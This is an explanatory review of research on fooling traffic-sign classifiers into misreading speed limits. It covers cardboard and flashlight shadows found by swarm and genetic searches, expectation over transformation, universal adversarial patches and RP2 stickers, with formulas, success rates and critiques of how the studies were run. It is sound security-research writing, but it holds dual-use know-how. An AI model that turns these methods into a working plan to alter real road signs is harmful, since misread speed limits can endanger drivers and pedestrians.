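# How shadows and adversarial patches make traffic-sign classifiers misread speed limits

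## How a camera system reads a speed-limit sign and how it can be attacked

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a US 25 mph sign and filmed the sign with an approaching camera. The neural network they tested misread the sign in all 220 frames and classified it as 35 mph in 95.91% of them.

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) is the vehicle function that finds road signs in camera images and works out what they mean. It is now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the US and found direct evidence that at least 13 use windshield cameras for TSR. However, researchers who try to fool TSR mostly test small neural networks on their own computers. A failure there does not necessarily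 mean a failure on the road, because several steps lie between the sign and the driver's display, and most tests cover only one or two of them.

### From the windshield to the dashboard

A sign-recognition system uses a camera behind the windshield, usually near the rear-view mirror (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). For most of the car's approach, the sign takes up very little of the image. According to Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset*, a motorway speed sign about 90 cm wide appears roughly 50 pixels wide at 30 m when filmed with a 1.3-megapixel dashboard camera. Its width in the image halves when the distance doubles, so at 60 m it is about 25 pixels wide. A camera with more pixels can read the sign from further away.

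Only the camera can read the sign. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, cannot make up for a camera's misreading. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) gives this as one reason why attacks on TSR deserve special attention.

Once the camera has captured the road scene, a detector searches the full frame and returns a box around each sign. One-stage detectors such as YOLO do this quickly in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain something and then examine each one, which is slower but has a reputation for accuracy. Many detectors also name the object in the box, so finding a sign and naming it may not be clearly separate steps in a real car. In attack research, they usually are, and a second network, the classifier, names the sign.

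Before the classifier runs, software cuts out the box (the crop) and resizes it, because these networks accept only one input size. In most attack studies that size is 32×32, or about a thousand pixels. If a 90 cm sign fills the crop, each pixel spans nearly 3 cm of the sign, so thin lines and fine texture mostly blur away while broad areas of light and dark survive. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues also point out in *Man vs. Computer* that resizing discards information in large images, introduces artifacts into very small ones and can cause trouble when the crop and the target have different proportions.

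The classifier is nearly always a convolutional neural network (CNN). Its first layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a simple local pattern such as an edge or a curve. Later layers combine these responses into larger shapes, and the last layer produces one raw score for each class of sign. Training adjusts the filters until the network classifies the labelled examples correctly. The network can learn to use any features that separate the training images, so it may not rely on the digits the way a person does.

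A function named softmax then converts the raw scores into confidence scores, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence score of class $i$, $z_i$ is its raw score and $K$ is the number of classes. Because the confidence scores add up to a fixed total, raising one class's score lowers the combined score of the others.

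The classifier picks the class with the highest score, however narrow the lead. In one photograph of an altered right-turn sign from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), "added lane" scored highest at 0.15, against 0.13 for the runner-up.

A car's camera takes many pictures of a sign as the car approaches. At 50 km/h, the car needs a little over four seconds to cover the last 60 m, and a camera that records 25 frames a second takes about 108 pictures in that time. An attack's success depends heavily on how the system combines them. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a vehicle would classify about every tenth frame and take a majority vote, so an attack would have to work over a range of distances and angles. Wang and colleagues later found that commercial systems commonly use a different design, which they call spatial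 memorization. Ordinary object tracking remembers a detection for a short time, typically under three seconds, but with spatial memorization the car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, no matter how long that takes. The system can therefore retain one correct reading from early in the approach even if it misreads the sign in many later frames.

The system finally sends its result to the driver or to the car's controls. Menon writes that the result may appear on the instrument cluster, the infotainment screen or the head-up display. A driver who sees a wrong number there can still look at the sign. Some vehicles, such as the Tesla cars that Wang and colleagues give as an example, also try to act on the signs they recognise, so a misreading can affect how they drive.

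### Why one speed limit passes for another

Speed-limit signs within a country are designed to look alike, which helps drivers recognize the type of sign before they can read the number. German signs have black digits on a white disc with a red ring, while US signs are upright white rectangles with the words "SPEED LIMIT" above the number. But this also means that only the digits distinguish one limit from another. Signs for 25 and 35 differ by a single digit, which is perhaps ten pixels across after the image is resized.

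Stallkamp and colleagues compared human volunteers with four kinds of machine classifier on cropped images of German signs. They found that misread speed-limit signs were mostly mistaken for other speed-limit signs. The classifiers matched the general shape correctly but got the number wrong. The only exception was a multi-scale CNN, whose errors did not cluster in this way. One of the two networks that attack studies now use as standard is based on its design.

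People also have trouble with speed-limit signs. The best volunteer recognised 98.32% of them but all of the blue mandatory signs, and speed limits made up more than 70% of that person's errors, especially at low resolution. The best machine, a committee of CNNs, got 99.47% of the speed limits right, almost the same as its score on all signs, so clean speed-limit signs are not especially hard for a good network. The similarity between speed-limit signs matters more when something disturbs the image, because the nearest wrong answer is another speed limit and an attacker only has to spoil the digits. It also makes the error harder to catch, because 35 is a plausible limit on a road where the sign shows 25.

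### The datasets and networks behind most results

Two public collections of sign images supply most of the test material. UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* covers 47 types of American sign, with 7,855 labelled signs on 6,610 video frames. Some frames are in greyscale, and the smallest signs are only 6×6 pixels. Many of the types are rare, so attack studies often use just 16 of them. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is larger, with 51,840 images in 43 classes. Stallkamp and colleagues took these from about ten hours of video they recorded in daytime traffic in 2010, sampling 30 images from the car's approach to each sign. They put all the images of any one physical sign in either the training set or the test set, so that a network couldn't do well by recognising a particular signpost.

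Eykholt and colleagues trained a classifier for each dataset, and later researchers reused both so often that they became the standard targets. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with about 739,000 adjustable parameters according to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024). GTSRB-CNN has 16.6 million parameters and a multi-scale design, in which the early layers also feed the final decision directly, so it uses local detail as well as overall shape.

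Both networks do well on clean images, though results under the name "LISA-CNN" are not all comparable. Eykholt and colleagues used 17 classes and reported 91% accuracy. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) used the same architecture on 16 hand-picked signs with good image quality and reached 98.69%. The 2024 comparison by Pavlitska and colleagues reports 99.71% on the 16 most common classes. On GTSRB, the best result on the public leaderboard run by the Institut für Neuroinformatik is 99.71%, compared with 98.84% for the average human. Poor baseline accuracy therefore doesn't usually explain why one of these networks misreads a sign under attack.

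LISA-CNN may be unusually fragile. Pavlitska and colleagues trained eight architectures on both datasets, attacked them all in the same way and found the two standard networks significantly more susceptible than general-purpose networks of similar or smaller size. LISA-CNN's architecture was the easiest of the eight to fool. A high success rate against it is probably close to the most an attack can achieve, and is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on an untested network.

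The bigger gap is in detection, the step before classification. GTSRB images are already cropped, with the sign roughly in the middle and a small margin around it. Even in tests with a real camera, researchers often locate the sign by hand. Zhong and colleagues drew a box around the sign in every frame of their outdoor video, and Eykholt and colleagues cropped each photograph manually. When Eykholt and colleagues varied the crop at random, the targeted success of one of their sticker attacks on a stop sign dropped from 100% to 70% of images against LISA-CNN, and from 80% to 60% against GTSRB-CNN. A real detector places its boxes less neatly than a person does, so the attacks would likely lose some success in a car. The detector might also miss the altered sign completely, leaving the car with no reading instead of a wrong one. A 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues found that attacks on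 classifiers still dominated the literature and that only a few studies filmed signs from a moving car.

### Terms for the attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output, while a person would still read it correctly. If a classifier $f$ gives the right label $y$ for an image $x$, the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$, close to $x$ by some measure, that changes the classifier's answer. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, so that $f(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class $y^*$, so that $f(x') = y^*$. Making a classifier read a 30 sign as an 80 is harder than making it read the sign as anything but a 30. The distinction matters for road safety because a reading of 20 and a reading of 80 have very different consequences.

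A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its architecture and weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects each score. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and has two main options. The first is to submit many images and watch how the outputs change, as Zhong and colleagues did with confidence scores. The second is to build an attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. The second option is more realistic against a car because manufacturers do not publish their models and, according to Wang and colleagues, no effective general method exists for reverse-engineering them.

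Tests also differ in where the alteration takes place. In a digital test, the researcher edits the pixels of a stored image, so adding a shadow to a LISA photograph with software is a digital attack even though it imitates something physical. In a physical test, the researcher alters the sign itself or the light on it, and a camera takes the picture. Physical tests are harder to pass because, as Eykholt and colleagues explain, distance, angle and lighting keep changing, the attacker cannot control the background, printers do not reproduce every colour exactly, and the change must be big enough for the camera to detect.

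In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too slight for people to notice could alter a network's answer, and that the same altered image often fooled other networks. Kurakin and colleagues printed images with such pixel noise in 2016 and found that phone photographs of them could still fool a classifier, but as Zhong and colleagues note, a camera at a large distance can hardly capture noise that fine. Researchers then turned to strong, visible changes confined to a small area. Sharif and colleagues put patterns on spectacle frames to fool face recognition, and in 2017 Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch (AdvPatch), a pattern confined to one region and optimised to change a model's output. Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on stop signs. Around the same time Athalye and colleagues developed expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises an attack for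 its average effect over random changes of distance, angle, brightness and blur, so that it does not depend on a single view. More recent attacks change the light on the object rather than the object itself, first with laser beams and projectors and then, in the work of Zhong and colleagues, with an ordinary shadow.

The usual measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated aim. Studies do not calculate it in the same way. Eykholt and colleagues count only images that the classifier reads correctly without the alteration:

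$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{images read correctly when clean and as the target when altered}}{\text{images read correctly when clean}}$$

In their 2024 comparison, Pavlitska and colleagues divide by all the altered images instead. Suppose a classifier reads 90 of 100 clean photographs correctly, and an attack moves 72 of those 90, and no others, to the target class. Dividing by the 90 gives a success rate of 80%, while dividing by all 100 gives 72%. The gap is negligible for classifiers with 99% accuracy, but it may not be for the original LISA-CNN, which has 91% accuracy.

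The unit used to measure an attack's success rate can matter more than the formula. Zhong and colleagues report success as a share of test images for their digital attacks and as a share of video frames for their physical ones. The thousands of test images show many different signs, while the 220 frames of the cardboard test show one sign under one shadow during one approach. A 100% success rate in that test therefore gives little idea of how often a second attempt, on another road, would succeed.

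## How a triangular shadow changes the predicted speed limit

Zhong and colleagues used a computer search to find the shadow that made a classifier read a 25 sign as 35. They simulated shadows on stored images, let an algorithm move them until the classifier failed, and then cast a real shadow in the position the algorithm had found. The attack adds no colours or patterns to the sign and only darkens one simple region. The researchers used nothing from the network except its confidence scores.

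### How the simulation darkens a sign

Computers usually store a pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, and a shadow lowers all three. Zhong and colleagues therefore convert the image to LAB, a colour space that separates lightness from colour. L is the lightness, A places the colour between green and red, and B between blue and yellow. If a shadow only removes light, it should change L but not A or B.

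They checked this on 400 images from the SBU Shadow dataset, a public collection of photographs with shadows. On average, L inside a shadow was 0.43 times L outside it, while the ratio was 0.99 for A and 0.90 for B. The ratio for B means that real shadows change colour slightly, which the simulation ignores. They also tried the YUV and HSL colour spaces and found that LAB worked best.

The ratio for L is the shadow coefficient k, the lightness inside the shadow divided by the lightness outside it. A smaller k is a darker shadow. To draw a shadow, the program multiplies L by k for every pixel that lies both on the sign and inside the triangle:

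$$L'_{ij} = \begin{cases} k \cdot L_{ij} & \text{if pixel } (i,j) \text{ is on the sign and inside the triangle} \\ L_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A and B keep their values, and the program then converts the image back to red, green and blue.

Suppose a pixel on the white part of a sign has a lightness L of 80, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 100. With k = 0.43, its new lightness is 0.43 × 80 = 34.4, a fairly dark grey. Because L measures how light a surface looks rather than how much light comes off it, this 57% drop in L corresponds to losing about 86% of the light by the standard formula.

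The same arithmetic suggests why a shadow might confuse a network. Suppose the digits have L = 10. Outside the shadow, the digits and background differ by 70. Inside it, the digits drop to 4.3 and the difference shrinks to about 30. The shadow's border creates a straight line across the white background with a step of nearly 46, making it a stronger edge than the outlines of the digits inside the shadow. People automatically recognise this line as part of a shadow, but a network that builds its answer from edges in a 32×32-pixel crop may treat it as part of the number.

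Zhong and colleagues did not test this explanation, but *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, by Wang, Mayor and colleagues, provides some indirect support. Its saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, suggest that the standard sign classifiers pick up features inside the sign, though not necessarily the text or the border that a person would use. The paper shows only a sample of these maps, so they are weak evidence about the mechanism.

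### How the search finds a triangle

A triangle's position comes down to six numbers, two coordinates for each corner. In the digital tests k stays fixed, so these six numbers are all the search can change. The objective is:

$$\min_{\mathcal{V}} \; f_{\text{true}}\big(\mathcal{S}(x, \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{V}}, \mathcal{M}, k)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i f_i(x_{\text{adv}}) \neq y_{\text{true}}$$

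Here $x$ is the clean image, $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of corners, $\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the triangle between them, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a mask that marks the sign's pixels. The darkening step $\mathcal{S}$ produces the shadowed image $x_{\text{adv}}$. The function $f_i$ gives the confidence score of class $i$, and $f_{\text{true}}$ is the score of the correct class. The search moves the corners to make $f_{\text{true}}$ as low as possible, and it succeeds only if another class scores highest.

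A common way to attack a black-box classifier is zeroth-order optimisation, which changes the input slightly and estimates a slope from the change in the scores. Zhong and colleagues tried this and found that the estimated slopes tended to explode or vanish. They think this is because the shadow's corners can only sit on whole pixels and each pixel is either in the shadow or out of it. A small move of one corner may change nothing, while the next small move flips several pixels at once.

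They used particle swarm optimisation instead, which needs no slopes. The program starts with a set of random candidate triangles and gives each one a velocity. In every round it sends an image with each candidate's shadow to the classifier and records the true class's score. Each candidate then adjusts its velocity, partly towards the best position it has held and partly towards the best position any candidate has found. Over many rounds the swarm gathers where the true class scores lowest.

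The run ends as soon as one shadow changes the predicted label, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. If no shadow changes the label, the program starts again from new random positions, for up to five runs in total. Stopping at the first success saves time, but the wrong class might lead the right one by only a very small margin, and the classifier could read a slightly different photograph of the same sign correctly.

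### What the digital tests measured

With k at 0.43, the SBU average, the search changed the predicted label of 98.23% of the test images in LISA and 90.47% in GTSRB. Successful attacks took an average of about 91 queries on LISA and 127 on GTSRB, where one query is one image sent to the classifier. These averages leave out the hardest cases, where the attack failed. Lighter shadows succeeded less often and generally took more queries.

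The two percentages cover every kind of sign in the test sets and count any wrong label as a success, so neither is a success rate for speed limits in particular. They also describe only well-lit signs, because Zhong and colleagues removed images in which the sign's average lightness (L) was below 120, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255. The percentages are calculated over all the remaining images, including those the classifiers misread without a shadow. This makes little difference here because clean accuracy was 99.63% for LISA-CNN and 99.00% for GTSRB-CNN.

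Giving the shadow nine corners instead of three raised the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 99.59% on LISA and from 90.80% to 97.59% on GTSRB. Zhong and colleagues considered the loss from using triangles acceptable, since a shadow with many corners looks unnatural, takes longer to compute and is harder to cast. That seems fair for LISA, where triangles already succeed almost every time. On GTSRB the extra corners remove about three-quarters of the failures, so the classifier reads some signs correctly only because the shadow is limited to a triangle.

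Extra runs of the search help less. Zhong and colleagues report success on 87.76% of GTSRB images with a single run, 90.74% with up to five and 93.22% with up to a hundred. The corresponding LISA figures are 95.91%, 98.36% and 99.18%. Results for what looks like the same set-up, a triangle with five runs, differ by a few tenths of a point in different parts of the paper, probably because the search is random.

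The headline rates also lack a clear independent replication. Wang, Mayor and colleagues used the released attack code to test a defence, and say they reproduced the original results. But their figures for the undefended GTSRB network match the original ones to the second decimal at all twelve values of k. A search that starts from random positions is very unlikely to produce such a close match, so the figures were most likely copied from the original paper.

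An attacker who cannot query the network in a car would have to rely on a shadow that fools one network also fooling another. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tested this as a baseline for their own defence in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*. They made shadows to fool GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, then showed the same shadowed images to four general-purpose networks, two convolutional and two transformers (a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another).

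These four networks classified at least 96% of clean images correctly. Their accuracy fell to between 56.7% and 71.1% on the shadowed German signs and between 58.4% and 61.6% on the shadowed American signs. The shadows therefore transferred only in part, fooling the new networks on roughly 30% to 45% of images, compared with more than 90% when Zhong and colleagues attacked the standard networks directly. The two studies did not use identical settings, so the size of the difference is approximate, but it is large and fits the earlier finding by Pavlitska and colleagues that the two standard networks are easier to fool than most.

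### Making the shadow survive a real camera

The basic search fits the triangle to one photograph. A camera moving towards a real sign will record it at other sizes and angles, in slightly different light and with some blur. The real shadow will also not be exactly as dark as the simulated one. Zhong and colleagues dealt with this difference in darkness partly by first casting an arbitrary shadow on the target and measuring its k. For the other differences, they relied on expectation over transformation (EOT).

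To apply EOT, the attacker first writes down a set of random changes, $\mathcal{T}$, that imitate what happens between the sign and the classifier. Zhong and colleagues included lower resolution, changes of brightness, changes of perspective and motion blur. They also drew a new k each time, so that the attack would tolerate a shadow somewhat lighter or darker than expected. The search then minimises the average score of the true class over these changes:

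$$\min_{\mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[f_{\text{true}}(t(x_{\text{adv}}))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i f_i(x_{\text{adv}}) \neq y_{\text{true}}$$

In a made-up example, triangle A lowers the true class's score to 0.05 on the original photograph, but the score averages 0.60 over the altered versions. Triangle B lowers the score only to 0.20 on the original, but its average is 0.25. The basic search would choose A, which works well on one image and poorly on most others. EOT would choose B, which is better for a moving camera.

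Nobody can calculate the average over every possible change, so Zhong and colleagues estimated it from the original image and ten randomly altered copies. Each candidate triangle therefore requires eleven queries instead of one. Eleven images are also a small sample of what a camera might record, and the average can be good even if the attack fails in a few views. More fundamentally, EOT prepares an attack only for the changes its designer included. Zhong and colleagues do not list badly placed crops among their changes, and such a crop weakened the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues.

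There is one more step, which concerns the wrong label. If the classifier read a shadowed 25 sign as 35 in one frame, 45 in the next and "stop" in the one after, a system that compares frames could notice the confusion. Zhong and colleagues wanted the same wrong answer throughout. They could not simply demand a particular one, because a single dark triangle offers too little freedom to steer the classifier to a chosen class. So they first ran the search as above and noted whichever wrong class $w$ came up. Then they ran it again, this time to make that class as confident as possible:

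$$\max_{\mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[f_{w}(t(x_{\text{adv}}))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i f_i(x_{\text{adv}}) = w$$

The attack is still untargeted, since the attacker accepts whatever wrong class the first search produces. The second search then treats that class like a target. It also makes up for the early stopping in the basic search by continuing to improve a shadow that already works.

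### The outdoor and indoor videos

Zhong and colleagues tested the finished shadows on five videos, one of them from the outdoor cardboard test. A shadow attack needs one strong light source, so they ran the indoor test in a dark stairwell, with four US speed-limit signs on the landing between two floors and a flashlight fixed on the floor above. They recorded 100 frames of each sign while walking up the stairs with the camera. The table shows how often the classifier was wrong and how often it gave its most common wrong answer.

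| Setting | Sign | Most common wrong reading | Frames misread | Frames with that reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, sunlight | 25 | 35 | 100% | 95.91% |
| Indoors, flashlight | 25 | 35 | 100% | 88% |
| Indoors, flashlight | 30 | 35 | 100% | 93% |
| Indoors, flashlight | 35 | 30 | 95% | 71% |
| Indoors, flashlight | 45 | Signal ahead | 100% | 76% |

In four of the five videos, the usual wrong answer was another speed limit, as expected for signs that look so alike. The exception was the 45 sign, which the classifier mostly took for a "signal ahead" sign, and some of the published frames show the prediction switching to "pedestrian crossing". Such a mistake would leave a car with no speed limit rather than a wrong one. The 35 sign was the hardest to attack. The classifier read it correctly in 5% of frames and gave a wrong answer other than 30 in about another quarter.

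The errors are highly consistent within each video, and shadows designed in simulation apparently also work on a real surface, without anything being printed. But with one shadow per video, the 620 frames amount to little more than five trials. The signs are American, which suggests that the classifier was LISA-CNN, the weaker of the two standard networks.

The outdoor tests used hand-drawn boxes and no detector, so the system could not miss the sign or crop it badly. Zhong and colleagues also give no error rate for the same signs filmed without the shadow. This hardly matters in daylight, where the network has excellent accuracy on clean signs. But a sign under a flashlight in a dark stairwell looks quite unlike the road scenes in LISA, so the classifier might have made some of the indoor errors even without the shadow.

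The attack is also untargeted, so someone who wants a car to read a 30 sign as 80 cannot set the search to produce that result. Large errors are still possible. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation of a shadow that moves with the sun, the classifier read a German 30 sign as 80 for about two minutes. An attacker could also try many signs and keep the ones that happen to be misread dangerously, but this gives much less control than choosing the misreading for a given sign.

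### One shadow over a whole approach

The five videos don't show how often a single shadow would keep working as a car approaches. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, studied this on many more signs, though only on stored images. Their data contained 1,306 of GTSRB's 30-frame approach sequences. They trained a GTSRB-CNN on 85% of these sequences and attacked the remaining 15%, or about 196.

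For each sequence, they looked for one shadow that would fool the classifier in as many frames as possible. The shadow keeps the same shape and darkness throughout, but it grows from frame to frame. They tried triangles and four-cornered polygons. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, they also searched over the darkness, with k from 0.3 to 0.9 (they specify an opacity, which is 1 − k). They softened the shadow's edge and added motion blur to make it look more natural.

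The search uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with random shadows, keeps the better half in each generation, and replaces the rest with mixtures and small random variations of those it kept. It stops early once a shadow causes enough errors.

The new part of the attack is called attention guidance. A second network, a vision transformer trained with a method named DINO, runs alongside the classifier and produces a map of the image regions it attends to. The search rewards shadows that change this map, as well as shadows that cause misclassification. A weight λ sets how much the map counts, and λ = 0 switches the guidance off.

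To measure success they count whole sequences. An attack on a sequence of $T = 30$ frames succeeds if the classifier misreads at least τ of them:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_t \neq y\big] \geq \tau$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted class in frame $t$ and $y$ is the true class. The sequence-level attack success rate is the share of sequences that pass this test. It is more demanding and more useful than a share of frames, because a car passes a sign once and either ends up with the right limit or doesn't.

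| Frames misread (of 30) | Triangle, no guidance | Triangle, with guidance | Polygon, no guidance | Polygon, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 29 | 40.4% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 56.9% |
| At least 27 | 50.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| At least 17 | 65.7% | 84.2% | 70.4% | 87.5% |

When the search was guided, one triangle made the classifier misread nearly every frame in about half of the sequences, and more than half of the frames in 84.2% of them. This is well below the near-total success in the outdoor video, but it better indicates what a shadow can do across many signs. With about 196 sequences, a figure near 50% has a sampling error of about seven points either way. The sequences again cover all 43 sign classes, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues do not report speed limits separately, but they show one 50 km/h sign on which both the guided and unguided searches succeeded. The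 unguided shadow darkened nearly half the sign, including the whole digit 5, while the guided one was smaller and left most of the 5 clear.

The comparison between the two versions may not mean what it appears to, because the printed formula seems to have the wrong sign. The genetic algorithm keeps the shadows with the lowest total loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(I'_t) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(I'_t)\big]$$

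In this formula, $I'_t$ is the shadowed frame. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$ grows as the attention map changes, so subtracting it rewards the change, as intended. But the classification term works against the attack when the classifier still reads the frame correctly, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ then equals 1 minus the confidence score of the true class. A shadow that leaves that score at 0.9 has a loss of 0.1, while a better shadow that lowers it to 0.6 has a loss of 0.4, so a search for the lowest loss would keep the worse shadow. The paper's algorithm listing uses the same expression and also keeps the candidates with the lowest loss.

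This could be a slip in the write-up, and the released code would show which sign the experiments used. If the code matches the printed version, the search without guidance was selecting shadows that didn't work, and it succeeded only when some candidate happened to reach the threshold anyway. Only the attention term would have consistently pushed the search in the right direction. The gain of 12 to 18 points for triangles would then be weak evidence for the value of attention, because the baseline was handicapped. The success rates do not depend on this, since they count misread frames.

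The shadow's growth is also questionable. MohajerAnsari and colleagues enlarge it over the sequence, for example from 0.6 to 1.0 of its full size, to imitate a car getting closer. But they first crop every frame to the sign and resize it to 128×128 pixels, so the sign stays about the same size throughout. A real shadow would grow in the camera image at the same rate as the sign, so after cropping and resizing it should hardly grow at all. Their shadow instead ends up covering almost three times as much of the sign as it did at the start, which a fixed piece of cardboard would not produce during a few seconds of driving.

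It's hard to tell whether this makes the attack look stronger or weaker than it should. A shadow of constant size would be simpler to optimise, since the search would not have to find a shape that works at several scales. Either way, the result comes from a simulation without a real shadow, a moving camera or a detector. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also studies digital shadows, along with simulated patches of light and obstructions. So the stairwell and the one outdoor sign remain the main physical evidence for this kind of attack.

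### Why a majority vote over frames may not help

Combining predictions from several frames works very well against errors that are independent from frame to frame, but less well against a shadow, which appears in every frame. If a classifier misreads a sign in 20% of frames and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 21 frames will be wrong for only about one sign in a thousand. A shadow that causes a misreading in one frame will probably cause it again a moment later, so adding frames from the same approach is unlikely to correct the error.

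Zhong and colleagues designed their second search with such a vote in mind, and their outdoor result shows how badly the vote can fail. The classifier read 35 in 211 of the 220 frames. If a car used every tenth frame, as Eykholt and colleagues assumed, the vote would include 22 frames. Even if the other nine frames were all among them, 35 would still win with 13 votes. A wrong answer would also win in the indoor videos, because the classifier gave the same wrong answer in at least 71% of the frames of each video.

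The sequence results give a rough idea of how often a vote over 30 frames would choose the wrong label, which can happen only if at least 16 frames are wrong. With guided triangles, 84% of sequences reached MohajerAnsari and colleagues' threshold of 17 wrong frames, so a vote would fail in at most slightly more than that. The true share could be lower because the wrong frames may not agree with each other. For instance, if 17 wrong frames split evenly among three labels, the 13 correct ones win. In the 64% of sequences that reached the threshold of 27, no more than three frames are correct, and the wrong ones would have to be spread over nine or more classes to lose. A simple vote would therefore fail in between 64% and about 84% of the simulated approaches.

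A vote can still work if some of the images do not contain the shadow. Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, put digital shadows on Google Street View images of five American signs, none of them a speed limit. LISA-CNN misread all five, with confidence scores between 0.78 and 0.94. They then let each shadowed image vote together with three older Street View images of the same sign, and the vote was right every time, which isn't surprising because three clean images will always outvote one altered image. They would also outvote a new speed limit on a sign that had really changed, so Etim and Szefer suggest a warning when the old and new readings disagree.

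## How printed patches and stickers change the prediction

A printed patch gives an attacker much more control over the image that reaches the classifier than a shadow does, because it can add new colours and shapes to a sign rather than only darken part of it. Most later work on traffic signs builds on two methods from 2017. One produces a single pattern that works on many images, while the other fits stickers to one particular sign.

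### One pattern for many images

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and a standard image classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in full view.

To design the sticker, they pasted a patch into many training photographs, each time at a random position, size and rotation. With white-box access to the network, they adjusted the patch's pixels to raise the score for "toaster". The objective is:

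$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T,\, l \sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ is a photograph, $l$ is the patch's location and $t$ is a change such as scaling or rotation. The operator $A$ pastes the patch into the photograph, and $\hat{y}$ is the target class. This is EOT, except that the average also runs over photographs of different scenes. Zhong and colleagues averaged over altered copies of a single sign, so each of their shadows is fitted to one sign. A patch that depended on a particular background would do badly on Brown and colleagues' average, so the optimisation tends to produce patterns that raise the target's score whatever surrounds them.

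Brown and colleagues believe the patch works because image classifiers learn from photographs that may contain several things but carry only one label. The network therefore learns to respond to the most salient one, and they think the patch produces stronger signals than any real object does. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the networks much less often. The patch must therefore do more than resemble a toaster, though this doesn't prove that salience is the reason.

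A traffic-sign classifier's input is a crop with only one object in it, so a sticker on a nearby wall would usually fall outside the crop. The patch has to be on the sign and affect the prediction more than the digits do.

A universal patch also has to be fairly large. Brown and colleagues note that other researchers had fooled a classifier on most images by changing one pixel out of 1,024, but those attackers knew the model, treated each image separately and accepted any wrong answer. A patch that must produce a chosen wrong answer across images needs far more area, especially against a network that wasn't used to train it. The team's printed patch had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

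Later papers often use Brown and colleagues' method as a baseline, but under different names. "AdvPatch" is a common abbreviation, but the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses "GoogleAp", and *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "Google AP". "Adversarial patch" can mean either this method or patch attacks in general, so a success rate reported under that name may not refer to Brown and colleagues' version.

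An adversarial patch's success on traffic signs depends mostly on its size. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, an undefended classifier read 98.38% of clean American signs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 75.87% when a patch covered 5% of the image, which is roughly a 7×7-pixel square in a 32×32 crop. Accuracy fell further to 58.62% at 10% coverage and 22.47% at 25%. Ji and colleagues found the patch method weaker than the three others they compared, but their patch covered only 3.5% of the image.

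### Stickers designed for one sign

Eykholt and colleagues named their method Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). It is a targeted white-box attack, and it looks for a change δ to one particular sign:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

The mask $M_x$ is a grid of ones and zeros that restricts the change to chosen parts of the sign. The first term of the formula keeps the change small, and λ sets the weight of that term. Eykholt and colleagues also found that the position of the stickers mattered. They first let the program alter the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured a few concentrated changes, to find where the network was most sensitive. They then shaped the mask to cover those areas and look like graffiti, and optimised again.

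NPS is the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues had introduced for their spectacle frames:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} \lvert \hat{p} - p' \rvert$$

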